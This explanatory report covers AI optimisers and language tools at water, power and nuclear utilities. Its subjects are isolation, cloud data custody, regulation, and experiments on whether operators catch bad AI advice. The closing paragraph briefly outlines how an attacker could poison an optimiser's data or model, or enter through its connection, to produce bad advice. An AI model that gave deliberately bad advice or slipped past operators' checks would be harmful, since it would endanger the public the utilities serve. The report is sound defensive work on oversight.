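The most capable AI models run on their makers' servers, and customers send questions to them over the internet. An isolated site can use only models that it can obtain and fit on its own computers. Eight Nvidia H100s, processors widely used for AI, have 640 GB of memory in total (80 GB each). That is enough for a model with 200 billion parameters (learned numbers) stored at two bytes each, which takes up 400 GB, but a model with a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 GB. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the larger model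 to 500 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy.

This limit hardly affects the optimisers that set doses and pump schedules. A random forest that predicts a coagulant dose runs on an ordinary office computer. Larger models matter for language tasks, such as explaining alarms, searching maintenance records and planning defences. According to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026), scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude to build a system that simulates cyberattacks from a plain-language description. A utility could run such exercises on a test network with no connection to its pumps, but they would be somewhat less realistic, and the utility would have to maintain the test network.

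### Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, uses a language tool called Neutron Enterprise, run on the plant's own processors, to search documents. The startup Atomic Canyon made the tool, and the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced it in November 2024. It does not optimise or control the reactors.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* reports that the plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages and describes a problem with a single valve that led to a six-month investigation. PG&E estimates that staff spend 15,000 hours a year looking for documents.

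Atomic Canyon's models turn each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to a worker's question and summarises them briefly. A summary can be wrong, but the original document stays unchanged, and staff can go back to the old search methods if the tool fails.

Accounts of how PG&E connected Neutron Enterprise differ but are compatible. PG&E and Atomic Canyon told The Markup (*For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*) that they were installing it on eight H100s without cloud access, so that internal documents would not leave the site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes it as running behind a company's firewall. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reports that it would integrate with the plant's existing systems, and Nuclear Engineering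 International describes the underlying platform as searching a plant's private servers. Together, these accounts describe a tool that runs locally on a company network rather than one that is air-gapped, and that network may have outside connections of its own.

The tool also depended on outside computing. Atomic Canyon trained its models on about 53 million pages of public regulatory records, with an award of 20,000 processor-hours on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Eight processors of similar speed would have needed about 104 days for the same work. Utility Dive reports that Atomic Canyon spent nearly a year learning what the plant needed and training the models. The company first tried general language models, but they handled nuclear terms poorly. Those attempts were made in 2024 or earlier, so today's models might do better.

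The cost looks reasonable for a plant of this size. If the processors cost $30,000 each, eight would cost $240,000. Halving the search time would save 7,500 hours a year, or $600,000 at $80 an hour, enough to pay for the processors in about five months. Software, electricity and support would cost extra. PG&E said in 2024 that it would have no hard data on savings until staff had used the tool for some time. For a water system serving 500 people, the same processors would cost $480 per resident.

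PG&E has used the tool regularly since August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). The state-appointed safety committee first heard about the project from the press, then sent a representative on two visits and raised no safety concerns. In February 2026 its consultant, Richard McWhorter, told the committee that people still make the decisions and validate the tool's findings, but he advised frequent reviews. Federal regulators approved Diablo Canyon's licence renewals in April 2026, and California law allows the plant to operate through 2030, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom welcomes approval of Diablo Canyon license renewals* (2026).

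Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup emphatically that AI should not run a nuclear plant "right now". But PG&E has mentioned maintenance and operations as possible later uses, and Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society doubts that generative AI at the plant would stay limited to one narrow task.

The wider industry is adopting similar tools. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon offered US nuclear plants an assistant called NIVA, which uses shared industry documents to answer questions. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) says another product, Neutron, connects to a station's own records. An *IEEE Spectrum* article, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that these language models work under human oversight and are kept out of plant operations.

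### Cloud hosting and data custody

Google's cooling system is the clearest published example of an optimiser that controls equipment from the cloud, though Google is not a utility and owned both the cloud and the data centres. A utility that rents an optimiser has to ask what data leaves its network, what can come back in and who can switch the optimiser off.

| System | What leaves the site | What can come back | Who can stop it |
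|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling control | Readings from thousands of sensors, every five minutes | Commands, which the local control system checks | Operators, at any time |
| Jacobs's advice to wastewater plants | At least the recommendations, which go to operators' phones | Advice only; operators decide whether to follow it | Operators, by declining it |
| RLCore's learned controller | Nothing needs to leave; it runs on a server at the plant | Nothing needs to come back | Operators, by taking over |
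| Neutron at Diablo Canyon | Internal documents stay on site | No commands to equipment | Staff, by using the old search |

The last column covers only people at the site. The service can also stop because of an outage at the cloud provider, a contract dispute with it, its bankruptcy or a broken fibre cable. Losing the service does little harm if fallback control is ready, but the utility doesn't choose when it happens.

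Some organisations accept cloud hosting for sensitive work that is separate from live control. The American Nuclear Society reports that Idaho National Laboratory planned to use Microsoft's cloud to generate the engineering and safety reports that nuclear licence applications require. PG&E, by contrast, chose to keep its internal documents on site.

A one-way gateway still lets data out, so the utility must still consider who will hold it. A year of the reservoir's pump records would show when the reserve is usually lowest, and therefore when losing the pump would hurt the town most. A foreign government might order a company under its control to hand over such records or to end the service. A contract can forbid a vendor from reusing the data, but a utility can rarely check whether the vendor complies.

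The utility can reduce this risk by sending less data. The pumping schedule requires only the reservoir's volume, the town's demand and the price, so the export could leave out place names and equipment models, though this would make it harder for the vendor to diagnose faults. Running the optimiser on site keeps the data within the utility but moves the cost to hardware and staff.

Even people who want utilities to use more AI accept that connection carries risk. American Security Project's *Cloud of War* argues that infrastructure operators urgently need AI to defend themselves, but also that cloud computing gives attackers more targets. In Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?*, Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, warns that cloud-connected AI software could create new vulnerabilities in nuclear plants.

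### When to connect

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which helped write the NCSC guidance, asks operators to write a business case for any new OT connection. The business case should state what the connection is for, which risks are acceptable and which senior person owns them. It should also state whether the plant would come to rely on an outside service, which would make the plant harder to isolate during an incident.

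An air gap is the better choice when an intrusion could do severe harm or the data is very sensitive, and the optimiser can work with information that is a day or a month old. The utility needs enough staff to carry files in and test them. It also needs a way to import urgent fixes within days, or it loses part of the security the air gap provides.

Exporting data one way to a connected, advisory optimiser suits most utilities that want price feeds, pooled training or a large cloud model. Decisions have to be slow enough for an operator to enter them by hand, and the utility has to accept that someone else will hold the exported data. For the reservoir, this arrangement gains the whole €120 on a sunny day, so a return path to the pumps would add nothing.

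A permanent two-way connection is worth considering when a plant has to act within minutes on information it can't collect itself, for example when a grid operator pays it to cut demand at short notice. The utility should then be able to patch its software within days, keep separate limits in the local controllers and run the plant with the connection unplugged. A small utility with no security staff gains most from outside expertise but is least able to meet those conditions. It would usually do better to share a specialist with neighbouring utilities and have that person advise its operators using exported data.

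## What laws and regulators require

Binding rules already cover many of the computers that keep water and power flowing, so a utility has to consider the law as well as engineering when it decides what an optimiser may control and connect to. Few of these rules mention AI. Most apply because of the harm a computer could cause if it failed or an attacker misused it, and an optimiser that only advises can still cause harm if an operator follows bad advice.

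### The 15-minute test for North American grids

In the United States, companies that run the high-voltage grid or large power stations must follow NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards, and much of Canada applies them too. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and can enforce them. They cover any computer that, "if rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused", would within 15 minutes harm equipment the grid needs to run reliably. The full definition, given in *Core Sector*, a glossary from the association of state utility regulators (NARUC), counts the 15 minutes from when the computer is needed or goes wrong. It also excludes redundancy, so a utility can't argue that a spare power line would have taken the load.

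A computer can meet the test whether or not it sends commands. Suppose two power lines feed a city, each carrying 600 MW. Each can carry 1,000 MW indefinitely, but 1,200 MW for only ten minutes before it overheats and sags. An advisory optimiser shows operators the flow on each line and recommends which generators to turn up or down, but cannot control them. One line fails, and the other now carries 1,200 MW, but the optimiser has frozen and still shows 600 MW on both. Operators relying on it leave the generators alone, and ten minutes later the second line sags into a tree and the city loses power.

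A real control room would have other alarms, but under the background notes to NERC's standard, utilities should not count a redundant computer, because a spare does not remove a security weakness. Such notes are not enforceable, according to *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025), training slides from ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees compliance. An auditor would probably still start from them.

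If operators instead work from SCADA alarms and consult the optimiser only to find the cheapest mix of generators, losing it would cost money but not harm the grid, so the optimiser would fall outside the definition. The classification therefore depends on what staff rely on, which can change even when the software doesn't. ERCOT's battery forecasts would probably fall outside too, because a wrong figure for later in the day would usually take longer than 15 minutes to do damage.

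Under FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), a utility uses NERC's "bright-line" criteria to sort the systems the standards cover into low, medium and high impact, with more duties for higher categories. For medium and high impact systems, the utility must vet the people who have access, check for security patches at least every 35 days, and authorise and record changes to installed software. Daily retraining, as in the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to authorise and record software changes, although the standards don't make clear whether a retrained model counts as changed software.

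The utility must also keep these systems inside an electronic security perimeter, which FERC describes as the logical border around their network. These duties normally do not apply to the cautious design, in which the optimiser sits outside the control network and reads from a one-way gateway. But if operators come to depend on its screen within the 15-minute window, the utility has to build a perimeter around the optimiser too. Many of the duties also apply to an optimiser that does not meet the 15-minute test but runs inside an existing perimeter, because the standards cover other computers on the protected network.

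Cloud hosting is harder to fit into the existing standards. A NERC team is drafting separate standards for it and has kept the 15-minute test. In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Alrich agrees with keeping the test but thinks NERC and FERC are unlikely to approve drafts that rely on two undefined terms, "cyber service" and "system".

### When the EU AI Act applies

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. In utilities, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure endangers them.

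The amendment added two paragraphs that affect optimisers. Under these, software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation does not count as a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety does, even if its purpose is to save money.

An optimiser that shifts pumping to hours when electricity is cheap fits the exclusion fairly well if a float switch keeps the reserve from running low. An optimiser that doses drinking water automatically may not fit, because too little coagulant could let microbes reach customers. If the same software only recommends doses, its vendor can argue that a failure endangers nobody until an operator enters the bad dose. That argument is weaker if operators accept nearly every recommendation, and no court has ruled on it yet.

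The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The last column below is an inference from those summaries.

| Example in the draft guidelines | High-risk? | Does the AI act by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system | Yes | No, it measures |
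| Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution or stability | Yes | No, it monitors |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic-flow software that gives insights but does not directly trigger changes | No | No |
| Forecasting demand to optimise a grid, with core safety functions handled separately | No | No |
| Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline, with independent safety systems still running | No | No |

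The two traffic examples suggest that advisory status helps a system avoid being classed as high-risk, but the water and grid examples show that AI can be high-risk even if it only watches for danger. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the draft, high-risk status depends on a system's intended purpose, and human involvement does not rule it out. For an optimiser, separate safety equipment may therefore matter more than an operator's approval.

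The draft also limits the category to organisations that their governments have designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same optimiser could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but not at a small one nearby. None of this is settled, because the European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and published the draft seven weeks before the legislators adopted the amendment with its new wording on failures.

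### Human oversight and the new dates

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

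Article 26 requires the deployer, here the utility, to follow the vendor's instructions and give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The utility must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. A utility that builds its own optimiser generally takes on the provider's duties too. The 2026 amendment did not change either article.

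Article 14 does not require a utility to approve each setpoint. A controller that operates within fixed limits could comply if it had trained staff, a clear display and a working stop control. An advisory optimiser almost automatically meets the requirement that people be able to disregard its output, but if the system were high-risk, its vendor would still have to explain its limitations and address automation bias.

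These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes utility supply. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI classed as high-risk under EU product-safety law, such as AI built into certain regulated equipment.

A high-risk system in service before the December 2027 date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This gives private utilities some reason to install early. But if a utility later connects an advisory optimiser to the pumps and removes the operator, that might count as a significant design change, and the utility would then take on the full set of duties.

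### NIS2 and the optimiser's supplier

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cyber-security directive, applies regardless of how the AI Act classifies an optimiser. It covers energy, drinking water and waste water organisations, generally those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. It also covers some smaller ones, including designated critical entities. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so details vary.

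Article 21 requires these organisations to manage the risks to the network and information systems they use in their operations or services. That is broad enough to include an advisory optimiser. Several of the required measures apply to it directly:

- The utility must consider the security of its suppliers, including the vendor that trains or hosts the model.
- It must handle vulnerabilities when it buys, develops and maintains the software.
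- It must control who has access, and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate.
- It must plan for backups, recovery and business continuity, which for an optimiser means a fallback that works.

Article 20 requires the organisation's management body to approve the measures and oversee them, so managers can't leave them entirely to the vendor. Member states must ensure that members of the management body can be held liable for breaches.

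Giving an optimiser control over equipment affects how often a utility would have to report incidents. Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 Directive requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to others. A utility probably has nothing to report if an advisory pump optimiser crashes and fallback control takes over. But if an attacker gains control of an optimiser that can write setpoints, the possibility of severe disruption may be enough to require a report, even if no customer loses water.

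### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants face the strictest of these regimes. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators to protect digital systems that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness. It also covers supporting systems that could harm those functions if an attacker compromised them. An advisory screen that controls nothing could therefore still fall under the rule as a supporting system if staff needed it to keep the plant safe.

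The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes a network with five security levels. Level 4 is the most protected and level 0 is open to the public, the reverse of the Purdue model's numbering. Data may flow only outwards from level 4 to level 3, and from level 3 to level 2. An optimiser at level 2 could therefore only advise. The guide is not binding by itself, but each plant's licence requires it to follow a cyber-security plan that the NRC has approved.

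In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC neither bans AI from reactor control nor approves it. The NRC ranks possible uses by autonomy, from software that gives a person insight to software that decides without human intervention, and expects that more autonomy may need greater regulatory scrutiny. The document search tool at Diablo Canyon is at the low end of this scale. A plant that proposed using AI for reactor control would have to satisfy the existing rules on digital equipment, which would be difficult for a model whose behaviour engineers can't fully predict.

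A May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations, so a nuclear plant operator planning an AI project now has to check the current wording of each rule.

### US water utilities

American drinking-water law regulates water quality more closely than the computer systems used to treat the water. A utility that uses conventional filtration on surface water must meet disinfection requirements and keep turbidity at or below 0.3 nephelometric turbidity units in at least 95% of each month's samples. These requirements apply whether an operator, a timer or an optimiser sets the chemical dose.

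America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 sets the main federal cyber-security duty. Community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and resilience, including the security of their electronic and automated systems. They must then write an emergency response plan, and review both every five years. They certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. The latest assessment deadline for the smallest systems covered was 30 June 2026.

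An optimiser belongs in that assessment even if it only advises, but the law does not require a firewall, an air gap or a fallback. The duty to carry out the assessment does not apply to most US water systems, because they are too small, or to wastewater utilities. Some states go further. New Jersey, for example, requires cyber-security programmes at many of its water systems.

In March 2023, the EPA tried to add a stronger check by telling states to evaluate cyber security during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two water associations joined them, and a federal court suspended the policy. The EPA withdrew it that October. Its technical advice remains voluntary, as do the NIST guide and the joint guidance on AI. A 2022 federal law provides for incident reports within 72 hours, but this requirement depends on a final rule from CISA.

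Staffing rules may also affect how much authority an optimiser can have. EPA guidelines call for certified operators to make the process-control decisions that affect public health, and states must reflect the guidelines in their own programmes or lose part of their federal funding. An advisory optimiser fits this easily because a certified operator enters each dose. Under automatic control, it is less clear who made the decision. Regulators have long accepted conventional controllers that dose chlorine unattended, so a utility could argue that the certified operator made the decision when setting the optimiser's limits. The utility would be sensible to ask the state before relying on that argument.

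### New York's audit

As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use at gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports the regulators' view that increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The regulators cited "growing dependency" as a reason for opening the audit, so it should not be read as an audit finding.

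According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and which kinds of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. Concerns include privacy and models that produce false information. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide the inventory of its AI use.

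The order creates a duty to report, and the published accounts of it include no limit on what the software may control. Sorting the list by type of model could also lead the commission to overlook the systems that matter most. K-water's automatic dosing software, for example, would appear under classical machine learning, which sounds less alarming than a chatbot. The commission would learn more about how much utilities depend on these systems if it also asked whether each one can change a setting and when the utility last ran the plant without it.

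## Whether operators catch bad recommendations

An advisory-only optimiser is safer than an automatic one only if operators reject its bad advice. NERC's view is that operators have the final input, but they may still accept bad recommendations.

Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice or lack of warnings without checking, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an operator might leave a pump off because the optimiser based its recommendation on a drifting level sensor. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator might overlook a slow fall in chlorine because the optimiser's screen shows no warning. Advisory-only use does not prevent omission errors and may cause some, because an operator without an optimiser might watch the gauges more closely.

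### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known test of both errors in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

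The aid did not flag six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these on average, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed 65% of these on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid still helped overall, because its prompts were usually right. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. At a waterworks, one missed contamination could outweigh a similar gain on routine decisions.

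The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They already believed it was fallible, so telling operators that an optimiser can make mistakes is unlikely to be enough to make them catch bad recommendations.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, yet almost all had shut down the engine.

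### Newer experiments with AI advice

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked students to steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with help from an automated adviser. In their second experiment, the adviser recommended the wrong direction on eight of 32 turns. The 56 students followed 75% of its correct advice and 57% of its wrong advice. They could evidently tell the two apart to some degree, but they caught fewer than half of the errors.

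*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 test items where the AI had low confidence in its answers. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the items it got right. On the items it got wrong, the change in their accuracy was not statistically significant, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

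Many experiments use students or online workers, who have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. This is probably the best reason to expect utility operators to show less automation bias than Skitka's students.

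But expertise only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

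Feedback may matter as much as expertise. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises two studies in which people relied on AI too much in difficult decisions but often judged it well in easy ones. By contrast, Pharmer and colleagues' students followed advice less often on hard problems (64%), where the adviser made most of its errors, than on easy ones (81%). The students saw a score after every turn, so they could learn where the adviser failed. An operator who waits one to three days for a bacteria test has much less chance to learn this.

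### Evidence from control rooms

Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a grid recommender called ACAT in a replica of a utility control room (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*). ACAT uses a neural network to recommend how to prevent overloads and voltage problems if a line or transformer fails. The study was a pilot of the method with one participant, so its results cannot be generalised to other operators.

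The participant worked through seven simulated problems, with and without the tool, ACAT. He took longer with it on four of them, and almost twice as long on one. On five he trusted it less than the written procedures on every measure, and on many he avoided using it. He had good reasons for this, because ACAT too often recommended load shedding, which he never needed, and it identified places by bus number (a label from the computer model) instead of the substation names operators know.

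Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped in two problems, because the participant solved them with smaller changes to the grid. He had already solved one of these without the tool, and he also needed smaller changes than on his first attempt when he repeated it without the tool, so practice could explain some of that improvement. He solved the other with the tool first, so practice on that problem cannot explain the better result. In four of the remaining five problems, however, he made larger changes with the tool than without it. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the test does not measure how many bad recommendations an operator would catch. Its clearest finding is that an operator may ignore an optimiser whose output is slow to interpret.

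Operators in other industries also refuse advice. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, told Chemical Processing in *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that an operator who can't explain what the software is doing is obliged to turn it off. Refusing advice protects the plant when the advice is bad but wastes it when it is good, so a utility could pay for an optimiser and get neither savings nor a useful second opinion.

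*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which used a simulated formaldehyde plant. It divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups. The first had basic controls, the second also had filtered alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added AI support. This design can separate the effect of AI from that of a better alarm screen. However, the participants faced failed equipment, such as a broken pressure controller, and not deliberately false advice.

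*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports that AI support in a simulated control room improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload. It also warns that operators who depend too much on this support may lose track of what the plant is doing, which would make omission errors more likely even as routine work improved.

More automation does not reliably give operators more time to think. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe two studies for the US nuclear regulator using simulated reactor emergencies. The studies compared software that needed consent for each step with software that went ahead unless a person objected. The more automated version sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload, and it sometimes increased time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks.

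It is also unclear whether a lighter workload would reduce automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier research as inconclusive on whether workload, inexperience and time pressure consistently make the bias worse.

### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose an optimiser makes eight recommendations a day, or 2,920 a year, and 0.5% of them, about 15, are unsafe. An operator who approves everything has an acceptance rate of 100%, while one who catches nine of the unsafe recommendations and accepts everything else has a rate of 99.7%. Managers would probably not notice the difference, even though only the second operator is a useful safeguard.

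A lower acceptance rate does not prove that operators are checking the recommendations. An operator who rejected one in ten at random would accept 90%, the rate for blowers at one of the Jacobs sites, but would catch only one or two of the 15 bad recommendations.

A utility can measure the catch rate by having the optimiser's engineers occasionally put a false recommendation on the screen. A supervisor who knows about it steps in before the operator enters the setpoint. This needs a fair number of trials. If operators caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, while catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range to about 50–70%. A hundred planted errors a year is about two a week, nearly seven times as many as the real ones in this example. Operators who expect tests may check more carefully, so the measured rate is probably too high.

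Real faults provide another test. When engineers discover that a sensor has been faulty, they can count from the logs how often operators refused the advice based on it. This takes little work and involves no deception, but it leaves out faults that nobody found.

Logged reasons help to distinguish a considered refusal from a random one. They work best if the operator records them at once, with the reading that supported the decision. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Automatic records avoid this problem. Amazu and colleagues used their simulator's logs to measure reaction times and count the procedures and plant displays each participant opened. A utility could use similar records to see whether an operator looked at the flow meters before accepting advice about a reservoir.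 Amazu and colleagues note that plants already record operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them.

### How many unsafe settings get through

The number of unsafe settings that get past both the operator and the interlocks each year is

$$R = N\,q\,(1-c)\,(1-b)$$

*N* is the number of recommendations a year, *q* the share that are unsafe, *c* the share of unsafe ones that operators catch, and *b* the share of the rest that interlocks stop. If operators catch 60% of 15 unsafe recommendations a year, they miss about six. If interlocks stop 95% of those, about 0.3 a year get through, or roughly one every three years. All these rates are illustrative, and an unsafe recommendation that gets through does not always cause harm, because a reservoir may have enough in reserve.

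The 60% may be too high. Skitka's students resisted 35% of the false instructions, and Pharmer's resisted 43%. Their advisers were also wrong far more often than the one time in 200 in this example, where an operator would see an unsafe recommendation about once every 25 days, or once every four months if five crews shared the work. Long gaps give people little practice and probably weaken their attention.

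Checking is also tedious. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking eight recommendations a day takes 243 hours a year, or about 28 hours for each unsafe recommendation caught.

The formula works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a fifth of the unsafe recommendations, about three a year, come from a faulty sensor that the operator and the interlock also rely on. Suppose also that operators catch only 10% of these, because the sensor reading agrees with the advice. The interlock stops none of them, because the false reading is within its limits.

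| Situation | Unsafe settings operators enter per year | Settings that also get past the interlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Operators catch 60%; interlocks stop 95% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Operators catch only 35% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Operators catch nothing | 14.6 | 0.7 |
| A fifth of the errors come from a sensor that all three share | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| The same, but the interlock has its own sensor | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| The same, but only the operator has a separate reading | 5.8 | 1.4 |

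Sharing the sensor makes unsafe settings about ten times more frequent, at one every four months. That is also worse than combining an operator who approves everything with an independent interlock. On these assumptions, a utility that can afford only one extra sensor should use it for the interlock. The float switch at the hypothetical reservoir is already independent in this way.

A faulty sensor also produces errors in clusters. If nobody notices the fault, the optimiser could make 15 bad recommendations in two days, and an operator who accepted one will probably accept the next. The yearly average would then reflect one bad episode rather than 15 separate chances to catch a mistake.

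### Remedies

Some experimental evidence supports putting an independent reading next to the advice. In three further studies, Skitka gave students written scenarios, one set in a nuclear power station, in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people who follow false instructions usually fail to look at other evidence, rather than looking at it and dismissing it.

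In the flight simulator, students followed most of the false instructions even though the gauges were on the same 14-inch screen. The recommendation itself therefore needs to include a second reading. For the drifting sensor, the screen could show "wait three hours" beside the sensor's 3,500 m³ and the 2,000 m³ that the flow meters imply. The evidence for this is indirect, because the students answered questions on paper-like scenarios and knew exactly how reliable each source was, which operators seldom do. The students also tended to favour whichever source called for action, such as shutting down the reactor, so an operator may question advice to wait more readily than advice to act.

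Explanations have a mixed record. Pharmer and colleagues told students in advance which factors the adviser considered, including the navigation rules. The students followed 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 85% in an earlier experiment without this explanation, and they followed more of its correct advice. Other differences between the two experiments could have contributed. Explanations attached to each answer look less promising. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw the AI's decision on an X-ray image and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by five when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by almost ten points when the AI was wrong.

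Seeing the adviser's confidence in each recommendation did not help Pharmer's students reject bad advice. The half who saw it followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, against 51% for the other half, a difference that could be chance. The displayed figures ranged only from 65% to 80%, so a wider range might work better. People can also see errors that the software's confidence does not reflect. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that experts' confidence ratings predicted a grid algorithm's behaviour in ways that its scores alone could not. An optimiser with a drifting sensor might report high confidence, because its calculation is correct for the reading it received.

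There seems to be no direct evidence that operators catch more errors when they receive fewer recommendations. They would have more time for each one, but *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports that reliance on AI grew even when people used it only briefly and over a longer period. An alternative is to give operators a choice, as in GridOptions, a tool that *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes. It offers grid operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and lets them decide. Comparing plans might keep operators engaged, though a wrong forecast could make all of the plans unsuitable.

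How operators accept advice may matter more than how often they receive it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. With an approve button, an operator can agree in one click but has to work out another setpoint to disagree. Under strict advisory-only use, the operator has to type in the recommended setpoint to follow the advice and can reject it by doing nothing. This is a modest argument for keeping manual entry, although nobody appears to have compared the two designs in a control room.

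In another experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference to either type of error, and neither did a "Verify" prompt beside each instruction or training that told students they must check. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

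Training about automation bias did better. Students who learned about the errors and how to avoid them followed 43% of false instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training. Practising with deliberate faults is slightly different, and there is no direct evidence on it here, but a utility could test it with its planted errors. The automation bias training had no effect on omission errors. Operators may therefore keep missing problems that the optimiser does not flag, so a plant needs alarms that use separate sensors and do not depend on the optimiser.

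## How far isolation stops attackers

Separate alarms and second readings help operators catch accidental errors, but an attacker can falsify both. The attacker could enter the control network through the optimiser's connection, tamper with the optimiser's data or model so that it gives bad advice, or attack the control system directly without using the optimiser.

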